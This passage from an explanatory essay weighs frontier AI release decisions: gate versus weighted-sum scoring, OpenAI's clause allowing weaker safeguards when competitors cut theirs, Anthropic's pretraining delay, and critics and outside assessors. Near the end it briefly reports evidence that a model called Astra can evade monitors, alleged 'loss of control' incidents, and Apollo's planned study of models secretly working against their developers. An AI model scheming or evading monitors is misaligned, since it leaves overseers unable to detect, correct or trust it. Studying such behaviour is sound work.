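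A weighted sum can lead to different choices from the gate. If the developer subtracts 20 points from the benefit for each unit of risk, it still gives the older model a full release. Before improving the safeguards, it gives the new model a restricted public release, which scores 40 points, rather than a release to vetted customers, which scores 15. With stronger safeguards, it chooses full release by 77.5 points to 70. In both of the new model's cases, the larger benefit makes up for a risk that the gate would reject.

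One weakness of the gate in this example is that it treats withholding a model as free of risk. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders fix vulnerabilities before attackers use them. If so, withholding such a model leaves some flaws unfixed, and releasing it to vetted defenders might carry less total risk than not releasing it. Scoring only the harm a release could cause would miss this benefit. OpenAI's decision to start with testers and then expand defensive use is reasonable, although the company hasn't published an estimate of how many attacks this would prevent.

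OpenAI has also not published weights for its criteria, a numerical limit on residual risk or a measure of benefit. A gate followed by a comparison of benefits can work without weights. But without a numerical limit, outsiders can't tell how close Astra came to failing, or whether OpenAI would have accepted somewhat weaker safeguards for a more useful model.

### Competitors and Anthropic's delay

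A developer's release requirements can also change because of what other companies do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presents this as a response to changes in the risks that already exist. Neither of OpenAI's September posts on Astra mentions using this clause.

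Unlike the rank reversals caused by Old in the invoice example, such a change can reflect new information. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents less harm. This reasoning becomes dangerous when many companies apply it. If ten developers each weakened their safeguards and added 2 per cent to the original risk, each could call its own addition insignificant, but together they would raise the risk by 20 per cent.

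The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's also gives limited protection. If the competitor weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI's minimum falls too. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent a gradual decline, and OpenAI has not said how large an increase in risk would count as meaningful.

Stricter standards can also put a company at a disadvantage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for shared safety standards. OpenAI said pausing the training and evaluation of its best models had hurt it competitively, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家.

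Under the proposal, every developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Requirements would become stricter as capability increases, and because they would apply to every developer, they would reduce the reward for being less careful than others.

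OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also slowed down, but before release, delaying the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. InfoCom reports that the company said its decision was independent of any safety incidents. Such a delay postpones every form of release, whereas OpenAI's limits on Astra affected only some users and functions.

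When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could hold back too, because he thought its Claude Opus 5.5 model already had a clear lead. He suggested that the company release no new model at that level or above until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. He didn't ask for a public commitment, because of legal concerns about agreements between competitors.

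His suggestion makes restraint depend on a company's position in the market. The leader loses little by withholding its next model, since customers have no better alternative, while a company that is behind loses more from the same delay. If both use a rule of this kind, they are likely to be less careful as the race gets closer, although the risk from the models may be the same. A shared standard could reduce this dependence. Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027.

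### Criticism and replies

Critics have questioned whether OpenAI's internal process is strong enough to enforce its gates. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign examining OpenAI's restructuring, focuses on who is responsible for decisions about testing, supervision and restarting work after an incident. It argues that OpenAI made commitments to state attorneys general on these matters, and that the nonprofit controlling the company's safety decisions must answer for them.

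California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state still has to prove these allegations. Florida's attorney general had earlier asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry instead of one company.

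OpenAI has also signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine parts of its work, such as alignment tests, monitoring and training. The company links these assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing numbers, but how many will depend on their access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of an earlier promise. Altman had said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors instead get the access each assessment needs.

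A six-person team from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether strong tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last question relates directly to the evidence that Astra can evade monitors. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

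The UK's AI Security Institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now arise earlier, during development. The institute wants to help the industry agree on technical standards but doesn't intend to impose requirements itself. For now, the developers in that effort would still decide whether a model passes.
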